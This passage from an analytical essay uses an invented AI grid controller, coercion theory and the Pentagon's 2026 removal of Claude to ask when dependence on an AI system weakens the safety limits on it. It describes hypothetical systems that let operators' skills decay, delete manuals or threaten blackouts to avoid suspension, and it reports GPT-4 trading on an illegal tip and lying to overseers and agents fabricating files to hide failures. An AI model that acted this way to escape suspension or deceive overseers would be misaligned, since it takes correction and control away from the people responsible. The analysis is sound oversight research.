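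Joan McGregor's account of coercion uses bargaining power instead of baselines. A stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, if it can influence whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil, and if it takes advantage of this. By year three the grid controller meets the first two conditions, but not necessarily the third.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* helps explain why the case is hard to classify by separating theories that focus on how the target's situation changes from theories that focus on the coercer. The loss of the operators looks much like coercion if we consider the specifiers' situation, but the system may have done nothing except balance a grid for three years.

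### The state's dependence on capital

Political theorists have long studied a similar pressure on governments. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that many market reforms automatically bring their own punishment, in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, asks why no government doubles the minimum wage overnight. The likely answer is that employers would cut jobs and investors would move their money abroad. No employer has to threaten the government for this to happen. A government cannot order firms to invest or hire, so it has to offer conditions that make them want to.

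Lindblom concluded that a market society can never be fully democratic, because the market imprisons policy-making. Farrelly broadly agrees but sees a trade-off, in which a just society carries out a reform when its likely benefits outweigh the likely punishment. This rule closely resembles the one for suspending the grid controller and has the same weakness. It covers how a government should respond to a punishment of a given size, but not how the punishment became so large.

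The comparison with the grid is imperfect. Investors can usually threaten and lobby as well as leave. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates Lindblom's idea with Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a factory. An investor of that size can talk to ministers directly. Capital's power to leave also doesn't depend on the state losing a skill, whereas a grid controller becomes hard to suspend largely because the operators forget how to do its work.

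In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test the theory that every government must protect the essential claims of those who own society's productive wealth. They found it false in a static sense, because once a government has appropriate taxes and transfers in place, virtually any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continual private investment. But the state may still be dependent in a dynamic sense, because a policy that would not reduce investment once in force can reduce it before then, while people expect the policy.

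A simplified example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a government taxes profits that owners take out of their firms to spend, but exempts profits they reinvest. If the tax is already in force and owners expect the rate to stay the same, they pay the same share whenever they spend, so they have little reason to invest less. If the government announces the tax a year in advance, owners have good reason to take their profits out before it starts.

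So the constraint can bind a government that is trying to introduce the right arrangements, but not one that already has them. A grid has a comparable difficulty. A region that has kept its operators in practice can enforce a limit with fairly little disruption. A region that decides to rebuild its control room must wait years for the new operators to be ready, and until then a suspension is almost as disruptive as before. In Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, the difficulty arises because investors anticipate the policy, whereas on the grid it arises because training takes time.

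Their static result is encouraging because it means that a dependence usually called structural may come from institutions that a government could change. But the result is about a model, and owners who would lose from the new taxes may be able to prevent them.

### Is the pressure objectionable?

Neither Lindblom's account nor the numbers show that anyone has done wrong. The argument that something is wrong with the pressure goes roughly as follows:

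1. Whether a safety limit stands should depend on the risk it guards against.
2. In practice, it also depends on the enforcement cost.
3. The party under the limit has produced part of that cost.
4. So that party has partly determined whether its own limit stands.
5. A party under a safety limit should not have that power.

Premise 1 is too strong. Specifiers who ignored costs would cut off power to a hospital to avert a trivial danger. A better version would let them consider costs too, except those that arise because the constrained party eroded the fallback.

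The qualification about the fallback is needed because a system that simply gets better also raises the enforcement cost, and it would be absurd to hold that against it. In that case, the region has gained something and can still return to the old methods at the old standard. Premise 5 also should not prevent a constrained party from earning a looser limit. Learner drivers earn one by passing a test that shows they are less dangerous, not by making their limits more costly to enforce.

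Premise 3 raises questions about causation that need separate treatment, so we assume for now that the system did produce some of the cost. The argument does not require the system to have intended this. A grid controller can have "partly determined" its own limit even if its designers trained it only to balance supply and demand, though that may sound odd. People set safety limits partly because they cannot be sure how a system will behave, so a limit that weakens as a result of the system's behaviour fails in the cases for which they wanted it, even if the system did not intend to weaken it.

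With these repairs, the conclusion is that a limit on an AI system should not weaken because the system has reduced people's ability to enforce it. This is narrower than an objection to powerful or popular technology.

The main objection is that the specifiers in year three decided correctly and that all their relevant beliefs were true. Being useful is not a wrong, and people depend on sewers and vaccines without accusing anybody of undue influence. The region might even have been right to lose the operators, if keeping another 33 people in practice would have cost more than it could ever expect to gain from them.

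The usual reply is that a decision can be right even if someone did wrong in creating the situation that called for it. It is sensible to hand your wallet to an armed robber, but this does not excuse the robbery. Coercion normally works by making it rational to comply, as Christian Coons and Michael Weber point out in a passage that Susser and colleagues quote with approval. So even if the specifiers reasoned soundly, the pressure on them may still have been wrong.

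Philosophers make a related distinction about responsibility for actions under coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose will collapses under a threat may have an excuse, while someone who thinks clearly and gives in may be justified, even if others foreseeably come to harm. Both judgments are about the person who yields, and the specifiers could be fully justified in letting the system run in year three but still be responsible for letting the control room empty in years one and two.

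In the robbery, the gun is enough to show that somebody has done wrong, but in the grid case wrongdoing has to be shown separately, and sometimes it can't be. The "good bargain" version of the objection seems right if the specifiers foresaw the retirements, understood the consequences of a later suspension, and accepted them in return for lower bills. It is much less convincing if nobody made that bargain, or if the people who saved money were not the customers who would lose power.

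### Four versions of the grid system

Imagine four versions of the grid controller in year three. In each, the specifiers receive the same warning of a 2 per cent chance of a $1bn blackout (the figures are again illustrative).

**The system is simply excellent.** All 40 operators have stayed in practice, so a suspension costs $10m and the specifiers go ahead with it. If the risk were only half a per cent, and avoiding it were worth $5m, they would let the system run, although they would have suspended it in year zero, when that cost $2m. So the system's excellence makes a limit somewhat less likely to hold. But there is no dependence here, and the specifiers have no more reason to complain than an employee who turns down a job elsewhere because her current employer has given her a raise.

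**The system lets the operators' skills fade.** This is the familiar case with 7 trained operators, in which the specifiers let the system run. It is the plainest example of pressure through circumstances, because nobody has made a proposal and nobody holds a false belief. Whether anyone has a grievance depends on whether the region was entitled to a working fallback and whether the system could have done its job while preserving one.

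Suppose the operators are still there, but the system deletes the manuals they need, and this alone raises the cost of a suspension to $90m. The specifiers face the same sums as when the operators' skills fade, and they make the same choice. The case against the system is much stronger, however, because deleting manuals does not help balance a grid and nobody would call it normal, so the two senses of the baseline now agree.

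In a close parallel from David Zimmerman's work on coercive offers, a destitute person on an island accepts a job for very little pay only because the employer has prevented anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman calls the job offer coercive because the worker could have done better without the employer's interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any coercion lies in blocking the boats, not in the offer. That view seems right for the grid, where the deletion is objectionable even if the system provides flawless service afterwards.

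If the specifiers think the manuals disappeared in an office move, they are also victims of manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that people can't know the origin of every choice they face and have to rely on reasonable assumptions. They imagine the public learning that cigarette packets carry graphic warnings because the alcohol lobby paid officials to turn smokers into drinkers. Smokers had understood the warnings, but not why they were there. The specifiers likewise know exactly what a suspension costs, but are wrong about why it costs that much. If somebody tells them the truth, the manipulation ends, but the $90m cost remains until somebody rewrites the manuals.

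An AI system might announce that blackouts will follow if it is suspended. If the system has information showing that this claim is false, the announcement is deception. If the claim is true and the system is only passing it on, the announcement is a warning, which is a kind of honest persuasion. If the system would cause the blackouts itself to make suspension less attractive, the announcement is a threat.

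*Coercion* considers an employer whose workers are voting on whether to form a union. An employer who would rather stay in business but commits to closing if the union wins is making a threat. One who would prefer to close if the union wins, and says so only to inform the workers, is giving a warning. The harder, disputed case is an employer who would prefer to close but makes the announcement to influence the vote. On Nozick's reasoning this is still a warning, because the employer would close anyway and only the announcement is meant to deter. By the same reasoning, a controller that truthfully predicts blackouts to avoid suspension is only warning the specifiers.

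That verdict is harder to accept if the system also created the danger it describes. The handout considers people who openly arrange for bad consequences to follow from someone else's choice. If they did so to prevent that choice, the handout suggests, the other person can fairly complain of being forced. A controller that let the operators' skills fade in order to make suspension cause blackouts would come very close to making a threat, even if its announcement were entirely true. To show that this was the purpose, investigators would need evidence that avoiding suspension had shaped the system's behaviour, for example because its training rewarded staying in operation.

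The specifiers would also need to look in a different place for each kind of conduct. They could find the announcement by reading the system's messages and the deletion by checking its file logs. Neither would show that the operators' skills were fading, and the specifiers might learn this only by asking the operators to run the grid themselves for a day.

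## When the AI system can be said to have caused the dependence

The case against pressure through circumstances rested on the assumption that the AI system had produced part of the enforcement cost. On the invented grid, people also contributed to that cost. Operators retired, the company hired no successors, and the specifiers let the control room empty while the system kept balancing the grid. Whether the system caused the $80m of dependence depends on how the region lost its operators and what would have happened otherwise.

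### Side effect, selection, design and strategy

Dependence on an AI system can be a side effect of useful work. It can also come from selection, when training or the market favours systems that people rely on, whether or not anyone wants it. A developer can design the system to create dependence, or the system can foster it as a way to reach some goal. A power grid, for example, could lose its human operators in any of these ways.

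| Route | How the grid could lose its operators | Who aims at dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | The system balances the grid so well that operators get no practice | Nobody |
| Selection | Engineers keep whichever version operators interrupt least, and that version leaves operators least to do | Nobody |
| Design | The vendor removes the manual controls so that the company has to renew its contract | The vendor |
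| Strategy | The system takes every difficult hour for itself because practised operators make a suspension more likely | The system |

The evidence is strongest for dependence that arises as a side effect, though the colonoscopy trials show how mixed it is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the worry from people who do a task to people who supervise an AI doing it. They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Users who have to approve one action after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code that passes its tests is correct.

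The same thing could happen to the grid's approval rule. An operator who has approved 500 disconnections in a row can still press the button but may no longer be able to tell which request to refuse. The rule would still hold, as the verifier proved, but it would protect customers much less. However, Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws on studies of related tasks and on developers' own accounts. They did not measure how much ability an overseer loses in a year.

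They also describe how selection could work. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by how users respond. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have studied it and refused. If training counts every approval as a success, it will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make overseers even less attentive. Some evidence supports the start of this loop. Users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and Sharma and colleagues found real conversations with the chatbot Claude that users rated favourably even as their beliefs or actions drifted away from reality. Nobody has demonstrated the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, but they do not run the test.

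*DarkBench* (2025) tests chatbots for "dark patterns", behaviour that steers users in ways they might not want. The researchers put 660 prompts to each of 14 models and had other AI models judge the 9,240 replies. One of the patterns, user retention, was prevalent in every model, and its rate reached 97 per cent in Meta's Llama 3 70b. The prompts are not a sample of everyday conversation, and the models, all released in 2024 or earlier, are now several generations old.

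A retention score is also weak evidence of how a model came to behave that way. The 14 models come from five competing developers, so a shared cause such as training on human approval seems more likely than one company's plan. But five companies with the same commercial interest could easily all design their models to keep users talking. A chatbot that keeps a user talking also hasn't necessarily made that user less able to manage without it.

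To show that a company designed its AI system to foster dependence, investigators would need internal messages or product targets. Mitchell and colleagues cite a guide to evaluating AI agents, from the analytics firm Amplitude, that has "retention" in its title. This is weak evidence, because many businesses track retention and a company can raise it just by making a better product.

The evidence for strategy covers only some of the abilities a system would need. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, the economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) describe an experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4 a stock-trading job and told it that insider trading was unacceptable. When they gave it an illegal tip, it traded on the tip and lied about this to its overseers. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating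 files. In both cases a system deceived people about its work, but neither is a documented case of a system making people depend on it in order to escape a limit, so on this evidence strategy remains a possibility that nobody has yet observed in practice.

### An incentive to weaken the fallback

Everitt and colleagues offer a precise way to tell a strategy from a side effect. In their terms, an AI system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a tool for raising its score. The test splits an action's effects in two. Keep the system's action as it is, but let the variable X take the value it would have had under some other action, d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal way of behaving,

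E[U, with X as d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

where U is the system's total score and E is the expected value, given what the system can observe when it acts.

This calculation needs numbers, but a causal diagram is sometimes enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the system's decision through X to its objective. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some numbers that fit the diagram. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, while finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

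For the grid, suppose that the specifiers will review the approval rule at the end of year three and that the system's objective is the money it saves. The path to look for is

early actions → state of the fallback → enforcement cost → decision at the review → later savings

The diagram admits an incentive on the fallback if the objective counts savings after the review, because the path is then complete. If the objective stops at the review, the path is incomplete because its last node contributes nothing to the objective.

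Suppose the system can save $200m over the first three years by doing all the balancing, or $190m by leaving one shift a week to the operators, which keeps the fallback intact. If the fallback is intact, the specifiers will keep the approval rule and the system will save $350m over the next three years. If it isn't, they will drop the rule and the system will save $380m.

| Illustrative score ($m) | Objective counts all six years | Objective stops at the review |
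|---|---|---|
| No practice shifts, fallback decays | 580 | 200 |
| Weekly practice shift, fallback intact | 540 | 190 |
| No practice shifts, fallback intact anyway | 550 | 200 |

The bottom row shows the imaginary split that the test requires. Under the six-year objective, the system would lose $30m if the fallback survived, so it has an incentive to let the fallback decay. Under the three-year objective, the state of the fallback doesn't affect its score.

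A short objective removes the incentive only if the fallback doesn't affect that objective in any other way. Practised operators might refuse more disconnections, for instance, which would lower the savings before the review. A suspension in year two would also lower them, and the specifiers are more likely to order one if they have somebody to take over. Developers could also make the later years count again by accident. If they compare versions of the system by whether customers renewed their contracts, they favour versions that left customers dependent, even though each version's own objective stopped at the review. This selection would happen through the developers' choices, so a diagram of one system and its objective would not show it.

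### Why removing the incentive is not enough

In the example, the system leaves the operators no practice shifts under either objective. When its objective stops at the review, it gains nothing from a weak fallback, but it still earns $10m more by doing all the work itself. The operators lose their skills as before, and at the review the specifiers drop the rule. Everitt and colleagues warn that their definition leaves out such side effects. Every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way even if the system has no incentive to control it.

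Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) address this gap in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They want to protect *delicate* parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Designers can remove the incentive to interfere with those beliefs by training the system on an objective that ignores any effect on its score that passes through them. On the grid, the objective could likewise ignore effects that pass through the specifiers' decisions. But this is safe only if the protected part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare something delicate but stable to a puzzle box, which is easy to open for someone who knows where to press but survives clumsy handling.

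Farquhar and colleagues show what happens without stability by simulating a service that recommends articles, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender scores a point for each click, users who click come back more often, and users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. Ordinary training gradually makes users' tastes more predictable. When the researchers removed the incentive to change those tastes, the tastes drifted less over the 2,000 steps, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted, however, and even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. Accuracy also contributed, because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows the same topics.

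A fallback that relies on human skill looks unstable in the same way, and on the grid its decline is tied even more closely to the quality of the AI's service than in the simulation. The operators lose their skill because the controller works well. If it often failed, it would keep handing the work back to them, and they would stay in practice.

How fast this happens depends on how people use the system. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is an empirical matter of degree, and that researchers can disprove it with a single example but can hardly prove it. The Norwegian doctors, who kept doing colonoscopies both with and without software, showed no lasting decline, so skill may be fairly stable when AI only assists. Skill is much less likely to be stable when the AI system takes over the whole task, as on the grid.

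Some parts of a fallback are more fragile than others. Printed operating manuals can survive years in which the AI system works well, though somebody has to update them when the equipment changes. A system that wanted to avoid suspension could still destroy them in a moment. Removing that incentive would therefore do a lot to protect the manuals but very little to protect the operators' skills, which fade without practice.

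Some effects are hard to classify as either deliberate or accidental. Suppose that the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones most likely to radicalise him. A recommender would have an incentive to show him those articles, but no incentive to radicalise him. Farquhar and colleagues call this an incentivised side effect and leave it for future work. Skipping practice shifts for the $10m is another example. A limit that forbade only deliberate attempts to weaken the fallback would not cover it, because the system would be doing what its owners pay for.

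### The regulator that cannot switch its AI off

Writing about central banks and other financial authorities, Danielsson and Uthemann describe AI as if it acted strategically: "In a sense, AI optimises to become irreplaceable." They argue that once it has become irreplaceable, switching it off may be impossible because it performs vital functions and the risk of disaster seems too high.

Financial authorities come to depend on AI through a series of successes. An authority first uses AI for routine supervision, where data are plentiful, the rules are settled and mistakes do little harm. The AI does well, so the authority trusts it with harder work, and eventually with financial crises. AI is far less suited to crises, because they are rare and each differs from the last. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, or about once in an official's working life. Danielsson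 and Uthemann doubt that restricting AI to advice would help, because officials have little left to decide if the AI offers them one sensible option and one disastrous one.

"Optimises" would be literally true only if the AI had an objective that it could serve by leaving the authority without alternatives, and Danielsson and Uthemann do not identify one. They treat AI as a rational maximising agent because this fits the way economists already think about financial instability, which probably explains the wording. The dependence they describe is mostly a side effect of the AI performing well, which leads the authority to give it more work and then to depend on it. In their account, the market also contributes, because data, computing power and expert staff are so expensive that a few large vendors are likely to dominate. An authority that wants to replace its AI may therefore find few others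 to choose from.

One passage comes closer to describing a strategy. It suggests that an AI may present the alternatives in a lopsided way to keep its operator from making an inferior choice. Even here, the AI would be aiming to get its advice accepted, and keeping its place would be a by-product.

The early steps of their story also rely on trust, a belief that can be mistaken. An authority could correct it by testing the AI on simulated crises. The authority faces pressure from its circumstances only at the end, when the AI runs functions that nobody else can perform, and testing will not relieve that pressure.

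### Competition, and the people who might resist it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole economies could become dependent on AI without any AI system seeking it. It holds that states and markets serve people partly because they need people's work. As AI replaces that work, people could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking".

They expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and may not last. Another mechanism, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, starts even earlier. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, companies stop training staff for it and young people choose other careers. A region could therefore lose part of its fallback before it installs any AI system.

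*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar erosion of control, in which companies hand decisions to AI because refusing would put them at a disadvantage. The economy then becomes too fast and complex to run without AI, people lose the skills to take back command, and shutting the AI off becomes more and more disruptive. The paper stresses that nobody has to seize power for this to happen, because a series of small, sensible decisions to save time or money is enough.

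In the terms used for the grid, this is a side effect of good work, with market selection added to it. That description fits the invented company well, because each year it would have had to pay for operators who rarely touched the controls, while its competitors did not.

Neither account measures how strong these pressures are, and both can make the outcome look more certain than it is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for this, objecting that their feedback loops only make things worse. People in these scenarios mostly look on, whereas in history they have organised. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have used strikes to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects employment more than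 the United States does and China controls its companies more tightly.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. They argue that people might not notice the process and coordinate to stop it, because companies that gain from AI will use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička's own argument partly supports them. He describes how early choices become hard to reverse and imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", such as employees and suppliers of AI companies, who would defend the system their livelihoods depend on. He also admits that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

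His criticism still seems right about inevitability. A union of grid operators could bargain for practice shifts, and a government could require them. But resistance would have to come early. People protest most readily about losses they can see, and customers cannot see operators getting out of practice while the lights stay on. If customers find out in year three, protesting will not produce 33 trained operators by the following week. A safety limit may also stop being enforced long before the society-wide collapse that the two sides are arguing about.

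If regions with different laws can install the same AI system and end up with different fallbacks, the laws are part of the cause. To work out how much the system contributed, we need to say what else we hold fixed.

### Caused, compared with what?

To say that something caused a loss is usually to say that the loss would have been smaller without it. "Without it" can mean several things, and the choice of baseline decides the answer:

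fostered dependence = actual dependence − dependence under the baseline

For the grid, the natural comparisons are no AI, a weaker AI, and the same AI used so that operators stay in practice. The table shows how much a four-week suspension of today's system would cost with the fallback that each alternative would have left in year three. As before, dependence is any cost above the $10m that a suspension would cost with an intact fallback.

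| Illustrative case | Operators in practice | Cost of suspension ($m) | Dependence ($m) | Fostered dependence ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 7 | 90 | 80 | – |
| Baseline: no AI | 40 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Baseline: a weaker AI | 15 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Baseline: same AI, regular practice | 30 | 20 | 10 | 70 |

The **no-AI baseline** attributes to the system everything that followed its arrival, including the company's decision to stop hiring. That is reasonable for a region deciding whether to install the system, because the region will bear all of those consequences. It is a poor guide to what the system itself did, since by this standard almost any useful machine would count as causing dependence. "No AI" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a world without this system or a world in which nobody expected AI. The two give different figures, since if anticipatory disinvestment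 had already kept young engineers out of control rooms, a region that never bought the system might still have only 25 operators left.

**A weaker AI** can serve as the baseline, such as the next-best product, perhaps one that handles quiet nights and returns difficult hours to the operators. This comparison shows how much the system's extra ability added to the region's dependence. But it can excuse every competitor when their products are similar. If a rival would have sold the company a nearly identical controller, the fostered dependence falls to about zero, and the same would be true for the rival had it won the contract. Neither system would count as the cause, even though either one would have emptied the control room. That is like clearing two arsonists who each lit a fire big enough to burn down the same house, on the grounds that the other fire would have been enough.

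One baseline is **the same AI, with operators kept in practice**. It changes only how the work is shared, leaving the system's abilities and the market as they are. This is a realistic alternative, since the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose include regular exercises in which people do the underlying task without AI, and rotations between assisted and unassisted work. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how much practice to assume. One shift a week and five shifts a week would give different figures, and data about the grid can't determine which is right.

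Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar choice in specifying how users' tastes would have developed without the recommender's influence. They could freeze the tastes at their starting point, use a rule for how tastes normally change, or simulate the recommender behaving in a default way that the designers trust. They consider the last option the most principled if the designers can simulate the system well enough, and it did slightly better than the others in their experiment. On the grid, the three options would correspond to keeping 40 operators indefinitely, assuming the usual pattern of retirement and hiring, and simulating the same controller on a fixed practice schedule.

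The practice baseline is the most useful of the three for judging a system under a safety limit. It picks out a loss the region could have avoided while keeping the system and most of its benefits. It also counts side effects in full, so a system can have fostered $70m of dependence even if its objective gave it no reason to.

The system may not have caused all of the $70m. If the system leaves a weekly shift free and the company refuses to pay anyone to work it, the company has caused the loss. If the company sends operators but the system keeps taking the work back, the system has caused it. If the system leaves no shift free and the company sends nobody, changing the behavior of only one would still leave the control room empty. The baseline therefore has to state what both the system and the company would do.

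## Decisions about AI systems that people had come to rely on

For the invented grid, we can choose how many operators remain and calculate the losses a suspension would cause. Nobody has such figures for a real AI system. But in 2025 and 2026 companies and governments withdrew, restricted or held back several AI systems, and their decisions give some idea of whether dependence changes what people do. For each decision, we need to know who depended on the system, who made the decision, what losses it caused, and whether a better fallback would have changed it.

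### Claude at the Pentagon

The best-documented case is the break between the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic and three other AI companies each signed a contract worth up to $200m with the department in July 2025. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks. Staff used it to turn large amounts of raw intelligence into readable summaries. Many reached it through the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the technology company Palantir that organises intelligence and helps identify targets.

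Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The department held that a vendor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official argued that the two categories contained a lot of grey area. The official said it was unworkable to negotiate each use separately or to have Claude unexpectedly block one. The official also claimed that an Anthropic executive had implied disapproval when asking Palantir about Claude's part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's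 president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied this.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Amodei added that these two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and would not interfere with operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

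On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He made the formal determination on 3 March, though some reports date the designation to February because of the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

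### Seven months to remove a model

Many people who had to give up Claude did not want to. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, staff and contractors described Claude as better than the alternatives. Some were "slow-rolling" its replacement because they were still building automated workflows with it. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay the phase-out, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Others complied, and some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

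Most of the expected difficulty was in switching to another model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple. But technicians have to remove each integration separately, the new model needs security approval before it can be used on a classified system, and users who have learned to recognize Claude's mistakes must learn to recognize those of its replacement. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

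The department said it finished the move in about seven months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said the move was about 90 per cent complete and all the Maven work had moved months earlier. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was about five weeks after the deadline, and the BBC could not establish why. Its report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also quotes people who said the department had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Their account and Michael's can both be true only if that work ran outside Maven and was part of the roughly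 10 per cent that had not moved by 10 September.

Nobody has published a figure for how much was lost in the change. Michael called it "great" and said that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he had a strong incentive to say so. The users who predicted a painful loss may also have been wrong, since the software developers METR studied could not reliably judge how much AI was helping them. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the government platform, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about Claude itself.

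Claude was hard for the department to replace for two reasons, and only the second was dependence in the sense used for the grid. The first was Claude's quality. The senior official who spoke to Axios conceded that replacing it quickly would be hard because the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. The second was that the department had no other model ready on its classified networks. Michael himself said that, with or without the dispute, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". By 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from eight other companies in classified systems.

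The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin faced the same instruction but expected minimal disruption, saying that no part of its work depended on a single vendor of language models. This was only a forecast, and a military contractor has good reason to sound untroubled by an order from the Pentagon. But if the forecast was right, the quality of Claude alone can't explain why the department found it so hard to leave, because Lockheed had access to the same Claude.

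### Whose limit did dependence protect?

On the grid, the people who depend on the system also set its limits. At the Pentagon, Anthropic had set the limits, and the department, which depended on Anthropic, wanted them removed. That dependence helped Anthropic defend its safety limits, because the department could escape them only by giving up Claude, and the harder that was, the more reason it had to accept them.

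The department had little power over Anthropic in Emerson's sense, because Anthropic hardly depended on it. Even if paid in a single year, the full $200m would have been about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the annual rate the company reported that February. Anthropic still refused after Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, a threat that put far more than $200m at risk.

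Dependence did not decide the outcome, since Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. After a public backlash, it had to amend the agreement to add protections against surveillance, so the department still faced some vendor limits.

Dependence probably affected the timing. Trump told agencies to stop immediately, but the agencies that relied on Claude most had six months, and the department kept using it through a war with Iran that began the day after his order. Amodei did not want to cut the military off either. He said soldiers should not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations, and he discussed a smooth transition with the department.

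The department can also be treated as the specifier, and the ban on Claude as its safety limit. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the ban by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

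Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company still shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. The grid example leaves out this kind of dependence, in which a customer who needs the next version is exposed to whatever the vendor builds into it, even if nobody can tamper with the current one.

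On this reading, specifiers decided that a system they relied on was dangerous and removed it despite the cost, unlike the specifiers on the grid in year three. But the specifiers who removed it had kept using it for seven months after formally calling it a significant risk. Either dependence forced them to live with a serious danger, or they did not consider the danger very serious.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard a parallel case in California, came close to the latter view. Hegseth had made his determination under two laws, and in March she temporarily blocked the part that rested on the narrower one. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her remark that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Her order left the department free to switch to other providers (Lin, 2026). In August she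 permanently struck down the part she had blocked, partly because it violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit, ruling on the broader law, found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. If the department's real aim was to punish Anthropic, its slowness is weak evidence of how long dependence makes people tolerate a danger.

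The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said not for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), which does not rule out other uses.

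The next vendor may not have the leverage that Anthropic had in February. The department now has several suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

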